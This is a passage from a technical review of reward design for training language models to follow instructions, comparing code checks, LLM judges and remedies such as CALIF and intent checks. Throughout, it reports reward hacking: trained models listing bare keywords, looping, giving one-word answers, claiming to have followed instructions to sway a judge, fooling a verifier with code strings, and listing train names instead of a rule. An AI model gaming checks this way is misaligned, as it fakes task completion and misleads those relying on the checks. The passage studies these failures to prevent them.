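| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.1% | 92.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 73.5% | 92.0% | 95.6% |

These scores are lower than the accuracy of a single comparison because they require beating every rival. With three rivals and independent errors, a judge that was right in 65% of comparisons would get 27% of items right, and one that was right in 90% would get 73%. The largest judge still failed on more than a quarter of the items. Jia and colleagues attribute the small judge's low score to its limited ability to verify detailed instructions.

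Factors other than size matter too, since one reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 66.2% on the same subset. The benchmark doesn't show how much a program would have helped, because some precise instructions may be hard to code. But when an instruction specifies a count, a program is more accurate than a judge and uses far less compute. In OpenRS training, the judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring the rollouts took 45% of each step's time.

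In an example from Liu and Wang, a user asked for a college recommendation in which the letter p appeared at least 15 times. One response contained 16 p's and the other 13, and neither named a college. Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, and an earlier one, Rubric-ARM, both generated a criterion for the letter count. ReVeR's judge counted with a program and chose the response with 16 p's in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge had no tools and chose the response with 13 in all three repeats, whichever response came first. In one order, its output included the claim that only the response with 13 had enough p's.

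### VerIF: code for hard constraints, a reasoning model for soft ones

VerIF, which Peng and colleagues published in June 2025, divides constraints between programs and a judge by type. Python functions check "hard" constraints, such as length and keywords. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before its verdict, judges "soft" constraints, such as style and content. Peng and colleagues describe format as hard, but they count it as soft in their training set statistics because some formats, such as a hierarchical layout, are difficult to check in Python.

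Their pilot experiment on pairs of responses supported the division. When the worse response broke only soft constraints, code identified the better one in 13.2% of pairs, and the judge, QwQ-32B, did so in 48.1%. Across all pairs, code alone was right 48.6% of the time, the judge alone 37.4%, and the two combined 58.1%.

In training, the reward is the average of two pass/fail results:

R = (H + S) / 2

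H is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint, and S is 1 if it meets every soft one. Otherwise each is 0, so the only possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The training instructions had an average of 6.2 constraints, and 77.7% of all constraints were soft, so an average instruction had about five soft constraints and one or two hard ones. Breaking one hard constraint, such as a word limit, therefore lowers the reward by 0.5, and so does breaking either one soft constraint or all five.

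Peng and colleagues trained versions of Tülu 3 SFT with the full reward and with parts of it removed. The figures are percentages. Multi-IF tests instructions over several turns in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Reward | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
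| VerIF | code | judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| "w/o code*" | judge | judge | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| "w/o code" | not graded | judge | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| "w/o LLM" | code | not graded | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The row marked with an asterisk compares code with a judge on the same constraints. In the "w/o code" row without an asterisk, nothing graded the hard constraints, so the fall from 84.5 to 76.2 on IFEval measures the value of rewarding those constraints at all. Moving them from code to the judge lowered the score by only 2.8 points, about 15 of IFEval's 541 prompts.

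Code still beat the judge on all three tests, which is stronger evidence than the IFEval gap alone. IFEval is the weakest of the three tests because Peng and colleagues used it to choose which checkpoint to report from each run.

The last row has a similar problem. Removing the judge left about 78% of the constraints ungraded, so the row's low scores don't show that code graded badly. But the model's CFBench score fell below its starting point, which shows a risk of rewarding only what code can check.

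The choice of judge model mattered more than whether code handled some of the checks. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge instead of QwQ-32B, the full VerIF reward led to a score of 76.9 on IFEval, below the 81.7 reached when QwQ-32B graded everything. Peng and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 performed poorly because the judge has to assess all the soft constraints in a single pass.

Training with VerIF also raised the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests answers to ordinary requests, from 7.9 to 22.0. IF-RLVR, which used only checks, had lowered judged quality on ordinary requests. VerIF's inclusion of a judge in the reward may explain the difference, but the other model trained with VerIF scored slightly lower after training, falling from 16.6 to 15.5.

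Grading a batch with QwQ-32B as the judge took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, or 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The smaller judge graded a batch in 120 seconds on one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

### Verifiable and fuzzy criteria in one rubric

Yu and colleagues' image-reading system sends the *verifiable* criteria in each rubric to their extractor and typed checks, and the *fuzzy* criteria to a judge, which compares the response with a reference text and scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. For a question about a sales chart, "gives the year of the peak" would be verifiable and "explains why sales fell afterwards" would be fuzzy.

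Yu and colleagues trained their grading model on data in which about 61% of the criteria were verifiable and 85% of the questions had at least one verifiable criterion. They withhold the image from the grading model because it might otherwise solve the problem itself and credit the response with the answer. When they showed it the image, false passes on responses with no final answer rose from 11.5% to 14.1%.

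Each criterion is also either essential or additional, whichever grader handles it. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it falls to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. This keeps extra detail from making up for a wrong answer.

Before adding the scores, Yu and colleagues stretch them within each group of rollouts. If a text comparison gives 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98, all above the threshold for that criterion, the stretched scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Stretching makes small differences matter, but it can also cause the gate to withhold a response's reward because of how others in the group scored, even though the programs grade each response on its own. By the published formula, a response that scores 0.97 on two essential criteria would get no reward if another response in the group scored 0.98 on each, because the 0.97s would count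 as partial scores after stretching.

The full method did better than RLVR on all three training sets. These are averages over 15 benchmarks, starting from a model that scored 73.5:

| Training data | RLVR | Robust Rubric Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

These gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points come from the whole method, including the extra criteria, the stretched scores and the trained grading model. For both methods, Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

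A separate audit of the grader isolates the programs. Yu and colleagues removed them and had the model grade every criterion, on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones:

| Measure | With programs | Without programs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary responses | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| False passes: no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| False passes: off topic | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| False passes: plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
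| False passes: written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The programs reduced false passes on every kind of faulty response, by between 0.4 and 3.6 points, but made no useful difference on ordinary responses. A developer who tested only ordinary responses could therefore conclude that the programs were unnecessary. Training can make faulty responses more common if they earn rewards, so error rates on them matter more than their initial frequency suggests. The audit graded a fixed set of responses and did not measure the effect on a trained policy.

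### ReVeR: hard rules first

In ReVeR, which Liu and Wang released in October 2026, the judge decides when to run a program. One model with 4 billion parameters writes the rubric and another grades each response against it. Both learned from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The rubric writer sees only the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues instead had a model read sample responses and list the ways they could fail. Liu and Wang object that a rubric based on samples can miss a requirement that every sample meets or every sample breaks.

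ReVeR labels each criterion as a hard rule or a principle. A hard rule is an explicit requirement, which the judge scores 0 or 1. A principle is a quality that a response can have to some degree, such as a sensible order of information, and gets a score from 0 to 100. The labels set a criterion's priority but don't determine whether a program or the judge grades it. For example, "Recommends a specific college" is a hard rule, but the judge has to read the response to decide whether it is met.

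The total score is

S = (number of hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 · number of principles)

The second part can't exceed 100/101, so higher quality can't make up for a broken hard rule. The pool notice has three hard rules and two principles. A notice that meets all three rules and scores 40 and 50 on the principles gets 3 + 90/202 = 3.45. A better-written notice that breaks only the word limit and scores 95 and 90 gets 2 + 185/202 = 2.92. OpenRS guarantees this order only if the weight on its checks is high enough.

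Under this rule, if the judge wrongly decides that a response breaks a hard rule, the response loses more than perfect scores on every principle could restore. The college example also had a hard rule that factual claims about the recommended college must be accurate. Both responses passed it because neither recommended a college.

Liu and Wang's results support giving hard rules priority. On instruction-following pairs from RubricBench, ReVeR matched the experts' preference in 75.8% of the pairs decided by hard rules and 43.4% of those decided by principles. The second group is probably harder, since principles are used only when both responses meet the same number of hard rules.

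The 4-billion-parameter model needed training as well as tools. With the same prompts and access to Python, it scored 27.7% on the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 before training, 51.5% after training, and 55.0% after further reinforcement learning for the rubric writer.

As a side effect, that extra training reduced the share of hard rules in rubrics for instruction-following prompts from 66.1% to 52.5%. It rewarded a rubric only when the preferred response scored strictly higher, and principles break ties better than pass/fail rules. The criteria that disappeared included requirements to write entirely in Spanish or entirely in capital letters. Training a rubric writer to predict preferences can therefore remove the criteria that programs grade best.

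Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using ReVeR and two pairwise graders that had no tools. The IFEval column shows strict prompt-level accuracy, and the Arena-Hard column shows scores adjusted for style.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.1 | 33.7 | 53.1 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 75.0 | 34.0 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 63.4 | 35.4 | 55.6 |
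| ReVeR | 76.0 | 34.0 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 76.0 | 37.8 | 54.6 |

After training with Rubric-ARM, the policy did worse on IFEval, and 56 of its 541 responses ended by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions. Only one response did so before training, and two did for each ReVeR policy. Such a claim may persuade a judge that only reads the response, but it doesn't affect a program that counts the words.

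The comparison doesn't show that the programs caused the difference. ReVeR also grades one response at a time and gets its rubrics from a different source. Rubric-RM also has no tools, but it produced only 17 such closing summaries or self-assessments and one explicit claim. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once.

### When a model writes the program

Both VerIF and ReVeR rely on code that language models write. One of the examples in Peng and colleagues' prompt shows how such code can go wrong. For the requirement that the word "huge" appear three times, the sample function counts every occurrence of those four letters, including those inside longer words:

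| Words in the response | Correct verdict | Sample function |
|---|---|---|
| "huge" three times | pass | pass |
| "huge" twice and "hugely" once | fail | pass |
| "huge" three times and "hugely" once | pass | fail |

A model that imitates this example would repeat the fault in every check that counts a keyword. The fault doesn't cause a crash, so only a test with words such as "hugely" would reveal it.

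Crashes are easier to notice. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded responses for ReVeR's training data, 29.1% of its programs stopped with an error or timed out. It had only one attempt per response and could not repair a failed program. The finished judge has three attempts. If all three fail, it must decide from the text and fail any required property for which it finds too little evidence.

ReVeR's judge also writes a new program for each response. These programs could define a word differently for two rollouts in the same group, and GRPO would treat the resulting difference in scores as a difference in quality. VerIF writes one function for each constraint and uses it for every rollout. Even if that function has a fault, it applies the same rule to all of them, and a developer can test and correct it before training starts.

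Viswanathan and colleagues reduce the influence of any single program by averaging it with a judge. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write checklists of yes-or-no questions for 130,000 user requests, with an importance weight for each question. The judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and they average 25 such scores. The model also writes a program, but only when it is highly confident that code can verify the item exactly. The program's result counts as 0 or 100:

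item score = (judge's average + program's result) / 2

If the program fails a response and the judge gives it 90, the item's score is the average, 45. If the program passes another response and the judge gives it 30, the item scores 65. A response that passes the program's check never scores below one that fails it on that item, because the program's scores differ by 100 and the judge's by at most 100. The judge still changes the size of the gap, which matters when the item's score is combined with the rest of the checklist. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of a program's mistakes, but it also lets a judge that can't count weaken a correct result. If the program can't process a response, the item uses only the judge's score.

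An earlier system, AutoIF, checks its programs more thoroughly by generating test cases for them and using a language model to filter out bad ones. Viswanathan and colleagues describe their own method as much simpler.

They used the weighted checklist scores to choose the better and worse responses for DPO. The table compares this with DPO that uses the same judge without a checklist. InFoBench tests models on many kinds of detailed instructions.

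| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Checklist with judge and programs | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

The checklist prevented the losses seen when the judge was used alone, and it clearly improved the InFoBench score. On strict IFEval, where programs should help most, the model only kept its original score. The comparison adds the checklist and the programs at the same time, so it can't show what the programs contributed.

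A bad criterion is still bad whether a program or a judge checks it. In another of Liu and Wang's examples, a user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings, without giving an interest rate. Rubric-ARM's rubric required the response to multiply an annual amount by the number of years, although the user had not said that the amount was annual. A program could check that multiplication correctly and still reward the wrong answer.

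### What OpenRS gained in training

OpenRS combines its judge with checks in a single sum, and its results are often the first evidence that readers meet for pointwise verifiable rubrics. As a grader, OpenRS with the 235-billion-parameter judge averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks, against 84.3% for the best open reward model. Jia and colleagues then trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards:

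| Test | Reward model | OpenRS, judge scores one output at a time | OpenRS, judge compares outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The average score rose by 2.9 points, but more than two thirds of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests a model's own skill as a judge. Scores on IFEval, the test closest to programmatic checks, rose by 0.7. Scores on IFScale, the other instruction-following test, rose by 4.2, and most of that gain appeared when the judge switched from scoring outputs one at a time to comparing them.

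These results don't isolate the effect of the checks, since Jia and colleagues report no training run without them and no ablation of OpenRS as a grader that removes them. They released the verifiable rubric with their code, and a run with the same judge and the weight on the checks set to zero would measure what the checks add.

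## Passing the check without doing the task

Pyatkin and colleagues publish a prompt that includes a math problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The response must also contain at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times and four other keywords. The overtrained policy printed the keywords in bold, one after another, then started the list again. Repeating the list enough times would meet all of these added requirements. The correct answer to the problem is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan a day, but none of the checks tests it.

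The programs in this example work correctly, so this is a specification error.

Training also made the model worse at ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2, Tülu-3-8B-DPO fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after IF-RLVR. Tülu 3's own RLVR stage, which had barely improved constraint following, left the score at 34.5. Pyatkin and colleagues also removed the constraints from IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each output answered the rest of the prompt. On both benchmarks, it rated the outputs from before training higher. According to *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the Tülu 3 team had already met this problem and responded by stopping training once general abilities began to decline.

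### Frontier models and released checkpoints

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in current frontier models. Each model answered IFBench requests with and without the added constraint. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each output answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. Every model did well without the constraint. Adding it lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that satisfied constraints most often.

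DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, gave one explanation that received an average score of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but averaged 2.00.

This comparison can't show that training on checks caused the poor answers, because the models differ in many other ways. The OLMo 3 family offers a closer comparison, since its developers released checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In all three matched pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. But the later checkpoints were also trained on other tasks, so the instruction-following checks may not be the only cause.

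Yoon and colleagues' own IF-RLVR runs, in the five settings described earlier, avoid this problem. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every setting. Word-level constraints, on which the original models did worst, had the largest gain in compliance and the largest loss of quality, and the answers to those prompts became much shorter.

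One request asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original Qwen3-1.7B defined all four but ignored the bullet instruction. After IF-RLVR, it replied:

```
!?!? preludes !?!? caprichos !?!? romances !?!? ballads
```

This passed the check and got a quality rating of 1.

### The term that the check leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an output. The probability of the output given both is

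p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every output, so the best output is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The left-hand term measures whether the output satisfies the constraints, and the checks test this. The right-hand term measures how probable the output would be as a reply to the request alone, which IF-RLVR does not reward. A bare list of four musical terms therefore gets the same reward as a list of definitions.

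They estimate the missing term with the average log-probability that the frozen starting model, given only the request, assigns to the output's tokens. The earlier likelihood bonus uses the same measure. During IF-RLVR on Qwen3-1.7B, the starting model's probability for a typical token fell from about 22% to 0.3%. It also fell across the OLMo 3 checkpoints.

Bayes' rule is an identity, but the claim that likelihood can stand in for quality needs evidence. A good answer written only in words of prime length would also be an improbable reply to the plain request, while the earlier experiment with a direct likelihood bonus produced loops, which are very probable and useless. A large drop in likelihood is a reason to read the outputs, but it can't replace reading them.

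### How much of the loss the constraints explain

Some constraints leave little room for a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. Human annotators screened IFBench for prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both, yet its three copying constraints deliberately require repeated text instead of an answer. One of them includes the instruction "do not answer the actual request!" IFTrain has similar constraints. A model that follows them gets a low rating for quality.

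These cases probably don't account for all of the loss. If each of the three copying constraints comes up as often as each of the other 55, they affect about 5% of prompts when each prompt has one constraint, or 10% when each has two. Even if the score on all of those prompts fell from 10 to 1, the average would drop by less than one point, and the measured drop was 1.55.

A more direct test is to compare outputs for the same prompt before and after training. Yoon and colleagues group the prompts by whether the original and the trained policy passed the checks, and report the average change in quality for IF-RLVR and for CALIF, their own remedy:

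| Before training → after | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | −1.26 | +0.01 |
| Fail → pass | −2.05 | −0.28 |

In the first row, the original policy had already satisfied the constraint with a better answer, so the constraint does not require the 1.26-point loss. The second row is harder to interpret because newly satisfying a constraint may itself lower answer quality. CALIF's small loss suggests that this effect is small, but CALIF turned fewer failures into passes, and those were probably the easier ones.

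The AlpacaEval result supports the same interpretation. IF-RLVR's checks don't apply to AlpacaEval requests, yet the policy answered them worse, so it seems to have learned to put less into its answers in general.

### How far to trust the ratings

All the quality figures come from language models. Yoon and colleagues show the judge the request without the constraints, so it may mark down an output that puts every word on a new line, even though the user asked for that. This penalises whichever policy obeys more often, so it exaggerates the harm from IF-RLVR. The pass-to-pass comparison avoids most of this bias because both outputs obeyed the constraints.

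The prompt also asks the judge to consider depth, which favours longer answers, and IF-RLVR made answers shorter. Brevity could therefore explain part of the difference in ratings between a full answer and a shorter one that is just as correct, but it can't alone explain a rating of 1 for a list without definitions.

The frontier comparison averages scores from three judges, but the training experiments use only GPT-5.6 Sol. The same judge also compared outputs from CALIF and IF-RLVR side by side, in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, tied 213 and lost 222. This rules out some problems with the 1–10 scale, but not a judge bias that affects both tests. Yoon and colleagues don't report human ratings.

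*LIFT*, a report from AI21 Labs (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), did compare judges with people, on a related task. People labelled 305 pairs of a criterion and an output, and judged that the output met the criterion in 227. Gemma-4-31B accepted 292 when it was given the whole document. When it was given only the passage that the criterion applied to, it agreed with people more often, but still accepted 45 of the 78 outputs that people had rejected. If the judges in the IF-RLVR studies are lenient in the same way, those studies understate the loss of quality.

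In the same report, Goldstein and colleagues also measured the effect without using a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and counted the words in its answers to held-out prompts. The median fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps, by which time the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 after 390 steps. By then, 38% of outputs had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the policy answered "China" and received the full score.

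### A bonus for good answers

Pyatkin and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, which is to reward general quality as well. If V is the reward from the checks and S is a reward model's score for the output, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

They set the threshold at 7 because that was about the reward model's average score. The first condition acts as a gate, since a fluent answer that satisfies no constraint earns no bonus. Among answers that pass the gate, a good one scores 1.5 points more than a poor one that meets the same number of constraints. If each constraint is worth one point, a good answer that meets two gets 3, while a poor answer gets 2.5 for meeting three and 3.5 for meeting four. Quality can therefore make up for one missed constraint but not two.

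| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and bonus | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The bonus restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Some of that may be due to a shorter run, since the bonus was tested for 1,100 steps with eight rollouts per prompt, while the standard recipe used 16 rollouts and typically ran for about 2,000 steps. Goldstein and colleagues object that a reward model scores general quality and can't detect whether a response did the requested task.

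Yoon and colleagues tested a smaller bonus of 0.1, awarded when a judge's rating exceeded that judge's average over the training data. They tried two judges, the starting model itself and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, and compared both with CALIF on IFBench:

| Starting model | Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | starting model as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 |
| | larger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 |
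| | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | starting model as judge | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| | larger judge | 41.0 | 5.32 |
| | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 |

Using the larger judge for the bonus gave the highest quality scores but less compliance than CALIF. The quality advantage is hard to assess because the judge that graded the results used the same prompt. A policy trained with that prompt may learn what scores well under it as well as how to answer better.

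### An intent check as a gate

Guo and colleagues make the judge part of the gate. Their training data combines length, format and keyword checks with softer criteria for a judge. They add an intent check, in which a judge reads the instruction with its strict constraints removed and decides whether the response does what the user wanted. The reward is 1 if the response passes the intent check, every programmatic check and every soft criterion, and 0 otherwise.

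The prompt for the intent check requires a response to address the instruction, follow logically, suit the type of request and be safe. Failing any one of these criteria means rejection. Most rollouts could easily fail with so many conditions, so Guo and colleagues chose instructions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct satisfied in one to four of eight attempts. Leaving in the instructions that were too hard lowered the IFEval score by 4.6 points.

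To measure hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that make a shortcut easy. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as the format. A model that copies the placeholder passes the check without writing a title. Small programs, which they call trip wires, look for copied placeholders, dummy list entries, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which a response matches at least one of these patterns.

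The trip wires never affect the reward. If they did, the policy could learn to avoid the listed patterns while still cheating in other ways. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also gives theoretical support for keeping a separate measure by proving that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting the wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. The paper's remedy uses correctness labels from an audit of some responses. It has worked in contextual bandits, which are much simpler than language models.

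With script-based checks alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate peaked at 65.7%. Guo and colleagues credit the intent check with lowering the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. Without that check, one policy answered a question about the sentiment of a restaurant review like this:

```
IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY
```

The prompt had asked for capitals, italics and few uses of the letter "y".

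The model scored 72.6 on IFEval before training, 90.0 after training without the intent check, and 83.7 after training with it. Its average on 12 tests of general ability stayed about the same, at 67.2 against 67.0. On FollowBench, a broader test of instructions, its score rose from 52.0 to 56.1, but its score on the content subset fell from 57.6 to 48.8.

The trip wires count only the shortcuts that someone anticipated, so one that looks for copied placeholders would miss the one-word answer "China". A model can also learn to exploit the judge. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the judge in the verifier to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

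### A stronger KL penalty

Raising the KL penalty, GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from the starting model, can prevent strange outputs, but it may do so by preventing almost all of the learning. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with seven settings of the penalty, from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality was 3.98, the same as before training, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0.

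Guo and colleagues also found a KL penalty ineffective. Policies trained with the penalty but without the intent check still had high hack rates, and adding the penalty to their full method lowered the IFEval score by 1.1 points.

A likely reason is that the penalty treats all departures from the starting model alike. It discourages the loss of content, but also the changes a policy needs to make to satisfy constraints that the starting model usually breaks.

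### CALIF's likelihood region

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) uses the starting model more selectively. Before training, Yoon and colleagues have the starting model write two reference answers for each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. They then compute each answer's average log-probability as a reply to the request without the constraints. The constrained answer gives a lower bound, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained answer gives an upper bound, ℓ₁.

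During training, a rollout has its own average log-probability ℓ, and r is the share of constraints it meets. Its reward is

- r if ℓ < ℓ₀
- r + α if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0
- 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁, or if r = 0

α is 0.1 in the main experiments. If the two references come out in the wrong order, there is no bonus, and a rollout keeps r as long as ℓ doesn't exceed ℓ₁.

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, with ℓ₀ = −1.5 and ℓ₁ = −0.9:

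| Rollout | ℓ | Check | IF-RLVR reward | CALIF reward | CALIF advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | −5.9 | pass | 1 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Full answer | −1.2 | pass | 1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Loop | −0.3 | pass | 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Full answer, constraint broken | −1.0 | fail | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

IF-RLVR can't distinguish between the three rollouts that pass. CALIF rejects the loop and ranks the full answer first, but in this group it still reinforces the bare keywords almost as strongly. The bonus matters more once every rollout passes, because normalisation then scales up even a small difference. This probably helps explain why CALIF preserved quality at every α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

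Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and left average quality at 4.59, slightly above the 4.51 from before training. Tests on Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
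| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |

Removing the lower bound gives results similar to those of ordinary IF-RLVR. Removing the upper bound makes answers longer and worse, though less so than the direct likelihood bonus did.

The upper bound can also reject good answers. It comes from one randomly sampled answer, and a second answer drawn the same way would exceed it half the time. Constrained answers are usually less probable than these samples, so the bound presumably rejects less than half of the good ones. Yoon and colleagues got similar results when they estimated each bound from eight samples, with constraint satisfaction of 28.7 or 30.7 depending on the width of the region.

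CALIF takes little compute, since it needs no judge and at most one additional pass through the starting model for each rollout. But it uses the starting model's answers as the standard, so if that model answers a request badly, CALIF rewards the policy for staying close to a bad answer.

### Content requirements inside the rubric

Goldstein and colleagues changed the prompts and the rubric together. In their training set, LIFT-Train, each task asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. Each constraint applies to one section, which might have to be in German or use the word "tournament" three times. Other constraints specify what the section must discuss, and a judge grades these by reading only that section. Following the outline accounts for 10% of the reward, and meeting the constraints on the text accounts for the rest. A document with perfect formatting and no content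 would therefore score close to zero.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on this set and, in a separate run, on IFTrain. After 180 steps, the scores had changed by these numbers of points:

| Test | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Median output length stayed between 389 and 534 words in the LIFT-Train run, and no high-scoring output had fewer than 30 words. Length alone is weak evidence that the run was healthy, because the tasks ask for documents, which are naturally longer than chat replies. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on a version without outlines, whose prompts are closer to IFTrain's. That run was healthy too, although its topics still differed from IFTrain's.

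The large gain is on the benchmark from the same generator as the training data. Gains are under one point on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which neither training set resembles. The report is good evidence that content requirements prevent collapse, but little evidence that they teach a model to follow unfamiliar constraints.

### What the remedies give up in compliance

The next table shows how much of the gain from training on the checks each remedy kept.

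| Remedy | Test | Before training | Without the remedy | With the remedy | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model bonus | IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 | 24% |
| Reward-model bonus | IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 | 45% |
| Intent check | IFEval | 72.6 | 90.0 | 83.7 | 64% |
| KL penalty of 0.05 | IFBench | 22.2 | 41.4 | 23.0 | 4% |
| CALIF, Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench | 22.2 | 41.4 | 28.8 | 34% |
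| CALIF, five settings | IFBench | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 | 43% |

Only the KL penalty and CALIF were tested with the same model (Qwen3-1.7B), training set and test, and CALIF did clearly better. The intent check's 64% comes from IFEval, whose constraints also appeared in training. The reward-model bonus also kept more of its gain on that test. Training Tülu-3-8B-DPO with the bonus or with CALIF gave about the same IFBench score (30 and 29.8), but the training settings differed.

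When a remedy lowers the score, some of the passes it removes are outputs like "China", which had no value. A better measure would count only outputs that satisfy the constraints and also answer the request. The overall pass rate on AdvancedIF comes close, because a response has to meet every criterion in an expert-written rubric. Averaged over the five settings of Yoon and colleagues, this rate was 28.3% before training, 27.6% after IF-RLVR and 31.8% after CALIF. IF-RLVR therefore didn't improve the rate despite gaining 18 points on IFBench, while CALIF improved it with a smaller IFBench gain.

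CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons across three such benchmarks, while IF-RLVR did so in 14. Three of CALIF's five shortfalls were on ComplexBench's measure of usefulness and accuracy, and each was less than a point.

### Shortcuts past correctness checks

Checks against known answers have the same weakness when they test only the cases in the prompt. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels. A proper rule might be that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A program that tests the answer on the same trains accepts this list because it reproduces every label.

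The remedy is to rename the trains and cars before checking again. The colours and other properties stay the same, so a real rule still passes, while a list of the old names fails. This second check is still deterministic and needs no judge.

Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano used shortcuts on 368, GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort on more than 80, and GPT-5 on four. Most of the shortcuts were on the harder tasks. GPT-4o and other models that had presumably not gone through RLVR used none. Two of the OLMo 3 models had gone through RLVR and also used none, so RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo 3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, used 13.

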